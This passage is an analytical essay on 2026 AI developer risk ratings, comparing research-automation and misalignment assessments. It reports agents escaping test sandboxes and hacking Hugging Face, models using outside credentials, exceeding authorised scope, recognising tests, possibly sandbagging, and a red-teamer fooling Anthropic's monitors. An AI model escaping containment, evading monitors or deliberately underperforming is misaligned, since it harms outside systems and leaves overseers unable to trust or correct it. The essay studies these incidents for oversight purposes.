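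In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its forecast for future models. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic did not name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, was more critical, and used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for the section on this assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

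### How the misalignment rating changed

Anthropic's ratings for misalignment followed a different course:

| Document (2026) | Automated research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 system card, July | Threshold not crossed | Very low risk |
| Risk Report, August | Low risk, held with less confidence | Low risk |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, 1 September | Low risk, with acceleration in line with the trend | Low risk |
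| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | Model not judged to meet the threshold | Low risk |

In July Anthropic had rated the risk from both Opus 5 and the slightly stronger Fable 5 as "very low". The August report covered Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, and an unreleased model. It rated the risk as "low", which is worse than "very low" on this scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) repeated the reason in September, saying that the company had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The rating changed mainly because of evidence about how the models behave, and had little to do with their ability to do research.

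The research rating also lost some support in the same report, but for a reason unrelated to the model behavior that made the misalignment rating less reassuring. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top to be told apart.

Results on one test even improved while research sped up. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Someone who tracked only the pace of research would have expected the danger to grow over those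 months, even though these results alone would have suggested that it was shrinking.

The fall may be less reassuring than it looks, because deceptive alignment would produce it too. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Harm before full automation

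In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of agents that it thought it had isolated. The agents communicated with each other and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

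Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached the internet and broken into outside sites, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху*. Dima (2026) writes in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Google and Meta also reported models that took unforeseen or forbidden actions during tests, and that none of these cases had yet had major consequences.

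Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. A benchmark of AI research ability would not have revealed this fault.

The attack on Hugging Face came about eight weeks before OpenAI announced even its research intern, and no developer had declared its research fully automated. A company that began looking for misalignment only when it reached a research automation threshold would have started too late. The agents needed hacking skill and a way out of the test, not the ability to run a research programme. OpenAI had earlier attached its misalignment safeguards to hacking, which seemed odd in a framework that also tracked self-improvement, but these incidents make that decision look better.

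This evidence shows only that an automation threshold cannot replace the tracking of misalignment. Defenders of the duplication argument claim the reverse, that tracking misalignment can replace the threshold, so they can accept every one of these incidents. The incidents even give them some support, because evidence that current models take harmful unauthorised actions is a reason to raise the estimated chance of misalignment, which shrinks the share of the total risk that comes from aligned models.

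### The missing case of harm from aligned models

Nobody has reported a serious accident or catastrophe that automated research caused while the models behaved as intended. This is some evidence against dangers from automating research with aligned models, since companies have now handed over a good deal of research. The evidence is weak, because people still choose most of the questions and these dangers mostly depend on automation going further. Some of them would also be hard for outsiders to see. For example, if an executive slowly gained exclusive control of a company's best models, there would be no victim to report it, as there is after a break-in.

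Two disclosures suggest that safeguards can fall behind research without any misconduct by a model. In its first filing for investors, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. The people responsible for the research had learned its pace from results that arrived late. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Anthropic also told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

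Anthropic's October filing also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, of at least six weeks, to improve both security and alignment. He said that no incident at Anthropic had prompted it. The company had evidently decided that its security needed time to catch up, which is the problem to be expected from the residual risk. In this case, though, the company slowed down, and nobody is known to have stolen anything.

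Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The rule applies however well the model does on alignment tests, so it resembles an automation safeguard more than a response to misbehaviour. But its main benefit could still be catching a misaligned model before it influences a successor, so a defender of the duplication argument could also cite the rule as support.

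techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can verify neither measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. The objection is fair, although the article concedes that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, which makes the earlier delay easier to believe.

### Why the readings are not independent

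The measurements of research automation and misalignment risk diverged, but many of the same people and models produced both. Developers largely assess themselves. A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to describe its models as safe, but it has conflicting incentives when it reports on automation. Reporting a high figure promotes its product, while declaring a threshold met brings outside review and possible delays.

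Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude led. If the true share were 20% and the rating model wrongly credited Claude with leading one in ten of the remaining tasks, the index would be 28%. But the same error rate in February would have produced a figure near 10%, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. Overcrediting could explain much of the rise only if it became more common between February and August, for example because a newer model did the rating.

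Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The report lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 helped debug the software Anthropic used to evaluate it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* quotes the company's admission that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The article calls this circular, since the tool used to look for the problem might be its cause. The objection is logically sound, but some sign that the model had interfered would make it stronger.

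A deceptive model that deliberately underperformed on research tasks could lower the measurements of both its research capability and its misalignment risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each measurement misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. Both would miss it only 4% of the time if the misses were independent, but up to 20% of the time if the same deception caused both. Two reassuring results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than two independent ones would be. A model that sought more responsibility might instead exaggerate its research contributions, which could make its research capability look higher than it is.

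In 2026, outside checks were much stronger for automation than for misalignment. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had also tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes.

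METR's evaluation is the stronger check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap". METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that it relies on AI companies for free access to their models. A government inspector with a legal right to the data would not need the companies' permission to examine or publish it.
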